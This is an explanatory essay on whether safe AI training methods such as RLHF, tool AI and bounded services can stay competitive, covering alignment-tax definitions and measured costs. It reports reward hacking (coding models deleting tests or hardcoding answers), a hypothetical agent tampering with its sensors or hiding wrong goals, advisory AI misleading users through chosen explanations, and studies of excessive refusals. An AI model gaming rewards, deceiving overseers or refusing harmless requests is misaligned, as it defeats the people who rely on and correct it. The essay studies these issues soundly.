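# What a convincing argument that a safe training method stays competitive would contain

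## What does it mean for a safe training method to be competitive?

A competitiveness argument is an argument that a safe training method's disadvantages, compared with the best unrestricted method, are small enough that developers will use it. Such arguments are needed because many proposals for safer artificial intelligence (AI) restrict what a system does or how it is trained. Some limit the system to giving people information or plans without taking actions itself (tool AI), or to answering questions (an oracle). Others restrict the training. In myopic training, each action earns only its immediate reward. Process supervision rewards the steps of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other and a weaker judge decides which wins. Any of these restrictions may make a system less capable or require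 more money or time, and a developer who accepts them may lose to one who does not.

Researchers have argued about this cost since at least 2017, in several vocabularies that overlap without quite matching.

### How developers make a model, and why they might restrict its training

A modern general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of such a model into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Fine-tuning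 trains the base model further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences, or from an automatic check where there is a right answer, as in mathematics or programming.

Costs continue after training because every answer requires computation, known as inference compute. This has become more important with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Restricting reinforcement learning, one of those later stages, therefore limits a recent source of substantial gains.

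The reason to restrict it anyway is reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) uses the term for a model that earns high reward without completing the task its designers intended. A reward captures only part of what the designers want, and training strengthens any behaviour that earns it. A coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests can fix the program, but it can also delete the tests or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected values. The problem affects capable models too. When Gui gave current coding models hard repair tasks in an environment from which the answer could not leak, nearly every model searched for a ready-made answer instead of working one out.

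A developer who worries about this can change what earns reward or who grants it. Alternatively, they can leave the training alone and limit what the finished system may do, so that bad habits can do less harm.

### The unaligned benchmark

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, points out that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, because anyone afraid of building a dangerous AI can build a spreadsheet instead. A safe training method should therefore be judged by how much the builder has to sacrifice to use it.

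Measuring what a safe training method sacrifices requires a baseline. Christiano suggests keeping a specific, possibly dangerous design in mind, working out how it could cause trouble, and then asking how close a safer variant can come to it. This design is the unaligned benchmark, the most capable system a developer could build with the same resources and no safety restriction.

Christiano's example has three parts, which developers would train side by side. A predictive model learns to forecast what the system will observe after a given series of actions. A reward model learns to predict the scores people give after seeing the actions and the forecast observations. The third part, a network that chooses the actions, learns by search, as AlphaZero did, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The search looks ahead through many possible series of actions,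 using the predictive model to forecast their results and the reward model to score them. Developers then train the network to quickly pick the actions that the slower search found. Christiano thinks such a system could plausibly outcompete people if its networks were powerful enough.

Christiano argues that it would also be unsafe, for two reasons. First, people can score only what the observations show them, so once plans become too complicated to follow, controlling what reaches the sensors may be an easier way to get a high score than improving the world. Second, many networks could do well in training while encoding the wrong goals. Nothing in the training record would reveal this, and it would show up only when the situation changed.

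The wider the gap between this design and the safe one, the more tempted each developer will be to take the risk. So Christiano asks for a safe method that gives up almost nothing, and ideally one whose overhead shrinks as a share of total resources as systems become stronger. One reason for such a strict standard is that people can often see that a method is not fully competitive, for instance because it forbids a technique that everyone else may use, but it is much harder to tell how far behind it will fall. They can then easily persuade themselves that the loss will probably be tolerable.

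Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was less sure that a good outcome requires meeting standards as demanding as Christiano's. Researchers could spend years trying to meet them without succeeding or learning that success is impossible, while a method that fell short might have worked well enough in practice. This seems a fair objection to strictness as a research policy, but researchers would still need to know how far a method falls short.

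### The alignment tax

The shortfall is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. It is how much less capable an aligned system is than an unaligned one, or how much more money or time it takes. The tax is negative if the aligned system does better.

Technical papers often use a narrower meaning. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) the tax is a difference between two scores on a set of general tests:

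tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre is the weights of the pretrained model, θ_safe is the weights after safety training, and Φ is the score. The narrow tax is easy to measure, but it compares a model with its own earlier state rather than with the unaligned benchmark. Suppose a base model scores 50, safe training takes it to 52, and unrestricted reinforcement learning would have taken it to 70. The narrow tax is −2 points, so safety training appears not to hurt performance, even though the safe method scores 18 points below the unaligned benchmark.

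Competitiveness can also be defined more broadly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts how complex a technique is to implement as well as any capability it loses, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt what fits their existing training process. Its technique adds synthetic documents to the pretraining data and needs no new algorithm, so it is competitive in this respect even before anyone tests it.

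### Three ways to divide the cost

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided competitiveness into two parts in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Training competitiveness is about whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training process without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is about whether the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI for. A method can have either one without the other. For example, reinforcement learning in environments that are hard to simulate may be too expensive for any team to keep its lead, however good the resulting system would be.

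Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts in the same year, distinguished three kinds of competitiveness. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if it is available as soon as they are, or not much later.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defined three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, using figures from InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions. A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, which Leike roughly guessed was 5 to 20 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3 in the case of InstructGPT. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a pretrained model into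 a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three months, with data and code to reuse.

Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra inference compute needed to recover it. If the aligned model matches the baseline only when it makes two attempts at every task and keeps the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts, but only on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent. Calculated as in the first example, it should be 30 per cent, because the baseline also makes one attempt at each of those tasks. The slip is small, but anyone comparing two published overheads should check whether each one counts the first attempt.

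A hypothetical example shows how the three divisions classify the same disadvantages. A company trains a coding agent and, to discourage reward hacking, rewards a solution only after an engineer has read it and judged it honest. Researchers first need two years to work out how to keep the engineers from being fooled. Wages and software then add 15 per cent to the development budget, and the reading delays release by four months. The finished agent solves 60 of 100 test tasks, compared with 70 for an unrestricted agent, though it also solves 70 if allowed two attempts at each task. It cannot write code for scientific simulations, because the engineers could not judge such code and so never rewarded it.

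| Invented cost | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of prior research | training, if the team must do the research itself | date | development, as a cost to the whole field |
| 15 per cent on the development budget | training | cost | development |
| Four months' delay | training | date | time to deployment |
| 60 tasks instead of 70, or twice the inference compute | performance | performance or cost, depending on how one reports it | performance (100 per cent) |
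| No simulation code | performance | performance | performance, but no number of attempts makes it good |

The disagreements are mostly about time and operation. Hubinger groups money and delay together because both reduce a developer's lead. This suits a team that knows how long its lead is, because a four-month delay matters little to a developer who is a year ahead but a great deal to one who is three months ahead. Otherwise, it seems better to keep delay separate, since spending more money may not make up the lost time.

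Operating costs have no clear place in Hubinger's scheme. When comparing the two divisions, Kokotajlo expected the cost of running a system to matter much less for control of the future than the cost of creating it, so the gap did not seem serious. That expectation has held up poorly. When a good part of a model's capability comes from inference compute, a method that doubles that compute adds a large expense that does not appear in the training budget.

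Hubinger and Kokotajlo also differ, more subtly, on what counts as performance. Hubinger means what the system could do if the proposal succeeded, while Kokotajlo means how well the actual system does. A method could have an excellent objective and still produce a model that never learns to pursue it, and only a test of the finished model would reveal the loss in performance.

In a comment on Kokotajlo's proposal, Christiano doubted that so many headings were necessary, because developers can usually trade cost against performance, and preferred to call a method "competitive with X% overhead". Christiano aimed for an overhead of about 10 per cent with iterated amplification, a scheme of Christiano's for building a strong overseer out of many copies of a weaker model, but said that the best existing version was not yet competitive. Even large differences in kind can be expressed as a cost,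 in Christiano's view, such as the cost of matching a nuclear weapon with conventional bombs. This approach works best for small steps in technology, because nobody has a clear idea of what a technology would look like after a thousand times more spending.

For the coding agent, the single figure depends on how the company divides its spending between development and running, as well as on the method. If the company would otherwise spend equal amounts on each, 15 per cent extra on development and 100 per cent extra on running give an overhead of 57.5 per cent. If running makes up only a tenth of the spending, the same method has an overhead of 23.5 per cent. The figure accounts for the missing simulation code only if somebody prices an alternative, such as hiring programmers to write it, and it doesn't include the four months' delay at all. Kokotajlo similarly replied that the monetary value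 of a performance gain varies enormously with the kind of competition, so it is safer to report both performance and cost.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano (2019), in the talk *AI alignment landscape*, distinguished paying an alignment tax from reducing it. Individual developers may choose to pay the tax, or governments and companies may agree that everyone will. Research can reduce it by improving algorithms that people already know how to align until they are competitive, or by finding ways to align algorithms that are already competitive. The coding company could pay the tax and ask for a rule that every rival must also have engineers read solutions, or it could reduce the tax by training a second model to do most of the reading.

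In a comment on Christiano's talk, Shah pointed out that the tax covers only the extra work of alignment, which means getting a system to try to do what people want. Work on making the system competent is counted separately. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. If the engineers who read solutions also catch ordinary bugs, part of their wages pays for competence, and counting all of their wages as a safety expense would overstate the tax.

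A competitiveness argument is mainly part of the effort to reduce the alignment tax, but the people who would have to accept the tax need the argument too. Christiano expects that society will be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for the sake of safety. But the larger the loss, the harder it is to get everyone to accept it, especially between countries, because a less careful country may overtake one that holds back its own industry. An agreement to accept a 10 per cent overhead is much easier to negotiate than an agreement to do without a whole class of products.

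### The double burden

A low alignment tax is useful only if the method is still safe. Hubinger warns that it is easy to focus on either alignment or competitiveness and neglect the other. He gives doing nothing as the extreme case of neglecting competitiveness, since it has no risk of directly causing a catastrophe but also changes nothing. The opposite failure, a competitive method that is no longer safe, is harder to spot because most safe methods have settings, and the settings that make a method safe also tend to make it less competitive.

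Suppose a coding agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks and cheats on 1 per cent when engineers read every solution. To save money, the company has them read only one solution in twenty, and the agent then solves 69 and cheats on 12 per cent. The company could truthfully report that its method reduces cheating to 1 per cent and that the method makes the agent solve only one fewer task out of 100, even though no agent it has trained achieves both.

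To keep safety and capability loss from being judged separately, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) first fixes a safety target, meaning a particular test and a tolerated rate of violations, and then measures the capability a model loses in reaching it. One can state the loss as a drop in scores or as the amount of training compute that drop is worth. At a tolerated rate of 2 per cent, the hypothetical method loses ten tasks, and the setting with the smaller loss does not meet the target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, also recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must come at the expense of the other.

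The developer has to take the same care with anything it does afterwards to make up lost performance. The coding agent reached 70 tasks by making two attempts and keeping the better one. If "better" means the one that passes the tests, a second attempt is also a second chance to pass them dishonestly, and the selection will keep a dishonest solution that passes over an honest one that fails. The cheating rate of 1 per cent came from single attempts, so the company has to measure cheating again with two attempts per task before it can claim 70 tasks for its safe method.

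## What has ordinary safety fine-tuning cost in practice?

At least one method that alignment researchers worked on, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become standard practice. Its reward comes from people's preferences. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and the leading developers of language models later adopted it. Its history is therefore the best available evidence of what companies give up by using an alignment method.

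### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

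The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests: SQuAD and DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage; HellaSwag, where it picks the most likely continuation of a text; and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would give people a reason to use unaligned models.

They repaired most of the damage by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning. In simplified form, the model then maximised

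average of (reward − β × drift) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

Drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty for it. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text, and γ sets its weight. With this term the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β to penalise drift more heavily worked less well, because it sharply lowered the reward and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD.

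Imitation and reinforcement learning together added about 1.8 per cent to the computation used to train GPT-3. For the largest model, imitation took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for the original training. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) These figures leave out the contractors' wages and the researchers' time, which may be why Leike's guess for the whole development tax was higher, at 5 to 20 per cent.

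In return, OpenAI got a model that people much preferred. Contractors chose the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, contractors chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. That fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors who had not produced any of the training data had similar preferences.

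GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than answer requests. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of further story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The public benchmarks mostly didn't measure this difference. The losses on them were real, but affected only a small part of what customers used the models for. Classification and question answering, which such benchmarks tend to cover, made up only about 18 per cent of use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

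### Whether larger models pay less

There was early evidence that the tax shrinks as models grow. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with first studying the tax. They found that modest measures such as a prompt did not harm the performance of large models. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported that their RLHF training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable (quoted in the essay *The case for a negative alignment tax*).

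Later results don't follow such a simple pattern. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that safety fine-tuning lowered the scores of three of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Scores fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. All three models are below Bai's threshold, but reasoning models well above it have lost far more. The training data also differed, since Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, whereas many later experiments fine-tuned on safety examples alone.

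### What reasoning models lost

These experiments measure the tax narrowly, as the score before safety training minus the score after it. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, using two datasets. Each refusal follows the same short passage of reasoning in DirectRefusal and a long chain of reasoning in SafeChain.

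Before safety fine-tuning, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4 per cent on three tests of mathematics and science, and gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of 1,000 harmful questions. Fine-tuning with DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8 per cent, but the average test score fell to 32.5 per cent. SafeChain lowered the average only to 56.3 per cent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 per cent of the questions. DirectRefusal took about ten minutes on eight chips, so a method that needs little compute can still nearly halve a model's reasoning scores.

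The result depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. s1.1-32B was made from an ordinary instruction-following model that averaged 40.8 on the same tests and gave harmful answers 16.7 per cent of the time. The SafeChain model scores 15.5 points higher than that parent model but is less safe. *SAVeR²* (2026), a more recent attempt to lower the safety tax, uses the reasoning model just before safety training as its baseline. That baseline is right for judging the safety step, but not for a comparison with the unaligned benchmark.

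Some of the drops also amount to only a few questions. AIME24, one of the three tests, has 30 questions, so the drop from 40 to 30 per cent after training on SafeChain is a difference of three. The DirectRefusal losses are too large and consistent to dismiss this way. Two other 32-billion-parameter models also lost about 15 points each on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after training on that dataset.

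Safety data can reduce a model's capability without making it safer. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of one of those models, LIMO32B, by 8 points, while the share of its answers that were harmful rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The other model, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, lost only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled the way this one already reasoned.

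DirectRefusal probably did so much damage partly because it trained the model to cut its reasoning short. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites other work in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. Whatever the full explanation, much of the safety tax appears to come from the choice of training examples, which a developer can change.

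### Keeping safety updates away from other skills

Another approach changes the training algorithm. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to improve safety, but part of that adjustment may disturb weights that other skills depend on. Two recent methods remove that part.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* finds this part from gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect a loss, which is a measure of error on some task. Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and a general skill depends only on the first weight. The method deletes the 3 and updates the weights with (0, 4). The skill stays the same, while safety improves a little less than it would have. In a real model, the calculation is

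g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient, U contains the directions that affect a set of reference tasks, and g̃ is g with those directions removed. A few hundred examples are enough to estimate U. The calculation holds only for small changes, so the method has to re-estimate U every few steps.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score from 64.3 to 57.3, and the projection brought it back to 63.0. The safety score on StrongReject, a test with harmful requests, rose from 44.8 to 90.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 87.4 with the projection. The projection protects only what the reference tasks represent, in this case helpfulness and truthfulness. On AdvGLUE, which tests whether a model still understands sentences whose wording has been tampered with, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score from 77.6 to 69.5, and the projection recovered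 almost none of the loss. The projection also increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

Older remedies did worse in the same experiment. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, much as OpenAI had mixed in pretraining text, took over four hours and left IFEval at 53.4, lower than with no remedy. Averaging the weights of the tuned and original models restored IFEval to 61.7 but cut StrongReject to 66.7. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such averaging had worked best in an earlier comparison of remedies for losses from RLHF, though some loss remained.

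Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, look at what passes through the model instead of at gradients. A layer multiplies each incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model and collect the inputs to each layer in a matrix K. They then allow only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. It follows that

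(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

so the layer gives the same output as before on those examples. This is possible because ordinary text hardly uses some directions in the layer's input, which leaves them free for safety training. In practice the method treats directions as free if the examples use them very little, so the equation holds only approximately.

On the same Qwen2.5 model, the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent. Scores on seven general tests barely moved, and some rose. The paper's summary gives the largest loss as 2.67 per cent, but Llama 3, an open model from Meta, did slightly worse. The share of its answers that a judge preferred on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 96.2 to 93.2 per cent. With this method, collecting more general examples protects general skills better but leaves fewer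 free directions, which makes the model less safe.

### Changing the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained separately, with and without extra documents about well-behaved AI. This is closer to a comparison with the unaligned benchmark, because the model without the documents is what the same resources would otherwise have produced. The documents make up about 1 per cent of the training text. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained without the documents made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time in written scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with them.

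The model trained without the documents averaged 49 per cent on seven capability tests, and the one trained with them averaged 45 per cent. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this a minimal tax, which seems generous for a loss of about a twelfth of the score. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining lowered the average by 2 points instead of 4. Each version took about 20,000 chip-hours to train, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

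| Safety training | Model | General performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | reasoning average 63.4 → 32.5 | harmful answers 60.4% → 0.8% |
| SafeChain (Huang and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | reasoning average 63.4 → 56.3 | harmful answers 60.4% → 30.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*) | Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval 64.3 → 57.3 | StrongReject score 44.8 → 90.5 |
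| Gradient projection (*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*) | Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval 64.3 → 63.0 | StrongReject score 44.8 → 87.4 |
| Null-space projection (Niu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH 74.8 → 75.1 | successful attacks 13.8% → 0.5% |
| Extra pretraining documents (*Alignment Pretraining*) | 6.9B model | average of seven tests 49 → 45 | misaligned choices 34% → 9% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also cover only fairly small open models, because developers rarely release versions of their strongest models from before safety training.

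### Refusals that neither kind of test counts

Most of these experiments measure safety on harmful requests and capability on harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, but would fail the capability tests. Those tests would probably miss a model that refuses harmless requests only when they look harmful, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

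*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used prompts of this sort in six languages to compare each of four open models with a copy whose tendency to refuse had been edited out of its weights. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. The paper measures the helpfulness lost to safety training as the share of comparisons that the edited copy wins. On average, this share was higher in the other five languages than in English by 19.3 percentage points for Google's Gemma-3, 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 and 0.6 points for Llama-3.3. For Qwen3 it was 10.3 points lower outside English.

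On ordinary prompts, the gap shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so a standard capability test would have missed most of it. Refusals were only part of the loss. Often both versions answered, but the safety-trained one gave less usable or less complete information.

The study is better evidence that safety training reduces performance unevenly than that it reduces performance overall. In a check covering three of the models in Chinese, Korean and Thai, the safety-trained versions won about 59 per cent of comparisons, perhaps because editing the weights had damaged the copies they were compared with. To avoid this problem, Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point, one with English safety data and one with other instructions. In English, the version without safety data won 57.9 per cent of comparisons, so safety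 training caused a modest but real loss of performance on such prompts.

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with survey questions about life and values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 per cent of questions on sensitive topics, such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4 per cent of neutral ones. The models often seemed to retain the relevant knowledge even when they refused. When a model refused a sensitive question, the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers were on average slightly closer to the real survey results than the answers it gave freely.

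In one 32-billion-parameter model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9 to 19 to 36 per cent over three stages of training, but the answers it gave did not become less accurate. A test that scored only those answers would have shown no loss in performance. Zahraei and colleagues also found no clear relation between a model's size and its excess refusals. The training recipe mattered instead, and OpenAI's GPT-5 combined almost no excess refusals with the most accurate answers on sensitive topics. Developers therefore seem able to remove most excess refusals if they measure them.

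### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can make a system more capable, and that researchers should look for methods that do. Its main example is RLHF, which companies with little interest in alignment adopted because models without it were much less useful. The essay also cites process supervision, for which researchers have reported a negative tax.

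The InstructGPT results support this only for usefulness. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first, even where a request might lead to harm. The finished model usually followed instructions, and when asked for toxic text it produced more than GPT-3 did. Customers mainly valued the model for following instructions. That counts as alignment if alignment means doing what the user wants, but people want more than that from a safe system.

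A commenter on the essay made a similar point with a different comparison, arguing that the model would probably have been at least as capable if raters had considered only helpfulness and ignored harm. Compared with that alternative, the harmlessness part of RLHF has a positive tax, even though RLHF as a whole beats the raw pretrained model. The essay's authors replied that RLHF does far more than make models refuse things, and that its benefits to capability and alignment come from the same process. They and the commenter can both be right, because RLHF as a whole was worth adopting, and a developer who wanted only helpfulness could still have left out the harmlessness training.

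Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can make systems more useful on average even if a safe advanced system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors agreed. A competitiveness argument has to address that difference in difficulty.

The record of RLHF is weak evidence that methods that restrict a model more deeply would stay competitive. RLHF added a small amount of training to a model that already had its skills, and developers could still use any other technique alongside it. Tool AI rules out building models that act as agents, and myopic training rules out training them to pursue long-term results. RLHF's effect on competitiveness doesn't show how much these restrictions would reduce it, especially if they rule out whatever is currently producing the largest gains.

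The remedies for the tax don't carry over easily either. Replaying old data, averaging weights and projecting gradients all protect skills that a model has already learned. If a restriction stops the model from learning a skill, these methods have nothing to protect. The developer would have to find another way to teach the skill, or train an unrestricted model first, which the restriction was meant to avoid.

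## What does an AI that only advises or answers questions give up?

Researchers have far fewer measurements of what tool AI and oracles give up than of what safety fine-tuning gives up, so the debate rests mostly on arguments about how work gets done and how machines learn.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making powerful AI agents safe. The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as an example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can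 usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky expected even very advanced AI to run as a tool by default.

Karnofsky thought such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, but didn't argue that it would win a race. Some people had objected that teams would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, and that the right answer was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be true, but the proposal does nothing to reduce the alignment tax, so everyone has to accept it. Enforcement would also be hard because, by Karnofsky's own description, anyone who has the tool can turn it into an agent by changing only the last step.

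Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that most software already acts without human approval. A car applies stability control without the driver's permission, because consulting a human on such decisions takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. People overestimate how much software only gives advice because that is the kind they see.

Yudkowsky also doubted that users could judge the advice. If a chess program recommends a move and the user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein would cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. A system asked only for plans that people can understand may still mislead them if it chooses explanations for their effect on the user. When people can't judge the advice, requiring their approval slows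 the work without making it much safer.

### The cost of human approval

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more to users and, separately, that acting makes a system better at learning and computing. The first, economic claim relies on Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed.

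Suppose a task takes 1,000 actions and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one. Approval then takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the AI also needs 30 seconds for each action, approval doubles the length of the task. If a later model needs only 3 seconds, the task takes 50 minutes without approval and 9 hours and 10 minutes with it, eleven times as long. Christiano hoped for safe methods whose overhead would shrink as systems became stronger, but the relative overhead of approving every action grows as they become faster.

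People could approve whole plans instead. If they spend five minutes on each plan of 20 actions, approving all 1,000 actions takes 4 hours and 10 minutes. Or they could approve only the actions that would be hard to undo. If there are 20 of those, approval takes ten minutes, but the AI takes the other 980 actions by itself. The company then has an agent with some human checks and has given up most of the restriction.

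Keeping a person involved may also make the result worse. Gwern describes advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. As the programs improved, players increasingly just picked from their suggestions, and from around 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a wrong click, decided more and more games. But chess is a favourable case for automation because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so a program is unlikely to pursue the wrong goal. In tasks where an AI might do so, a person checking its work can catch the mistake.

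### What acting adds to learning

Gwern thinks the claim about learning is more important. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Acting also lets a system choose what to learn from. Suppose engineers want to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, above which a part fails. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, ten tests locate it to within about a degree. If they test at random temperatures, they need roughly a thousand. In simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows with log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them and with 1/ε if it doesn't.

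Some skills barely appear in data that a system didn't help collect. A robot arm that moved at random would almost never grip an object, so a record of its movements would contain almost no successes to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games of Go, but it reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

Some of Gwern's examples don't count against tool AI. Attention, which lets a network concentrate on part of its input, and automatic searches for better network designs can both help a developer build a system that only gives advice. Karnofsky would also allow a tool to collect data through a fixed set of safe actions and to recommend further data collection to people. For example, the engineers could easily run their ten temperature tests by hand.

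The restriction becomes a serious disadvantage when a skill takes thousands or millions of attempts to learn. A developer could preserve the skill by letting a model practise in simulation and then selling it purely as an adviser. But rewarding a model for results leads to reward hacking, so this would also bring back some of the danger. Forbidding a finished system to act mainly makes it slower, whereas forbidding it to learn by acting may also make it less capable. Proponents of tool AI need to specify which restriction they mean before anyone can estimate how much competitiveness would be lost.

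### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that developers can meet the demand for advanced AI without building a general agent that pursues open-ended goals. People value services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. A collection of bounded systems could provide all these services if it included systems for developing new ones. Drexler concludes that self-modifying general agents "offer no compelling value" and that using bounded systems instead sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality.

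This only partly answers Gwern, because Drexler's services include agents with bounded tasks and systems trained by reinforcement learning. Drexler agrees that competition will favour direct AI control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or financial trading. High-level strategy has higher stakes and allows more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could pick one from a short list by instinct. People can also authorise rapid responses in advance, as the United States does in its nuclear strategy, which it has revised over decades. Keeping people in charge of such choices should therefore do little to reduce competitiveness.

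Drexler also suggests a way to reduce the time people spend on supervision. If thousands of agents share what they learn, a person has to advise on a common situation only when one of the agents first meets it. In the example above, if people have already approved the kinds of action that make up 950 of the 1,000, approving the other 50 takes 25 minutes. The time saved depends on recognising familiar situations correctly, since a new action mistaken for an approved one would escape review.

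Drexler bases the claim of equal efficiency on how engineers organise complex work, and did not measure the efficiency of either approach. Part of that reasoning now looks weak. Drexler saw little reason to expect that training one system on radically different tasks would help, but developers now pretrain a single general-purpose model and use it for tasks as different as translation and programming. Drexler also concedes that advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and that somebody probably will build them unless others prevent it. Connected services might even start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

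### Oracles whose answers sometimes go unread

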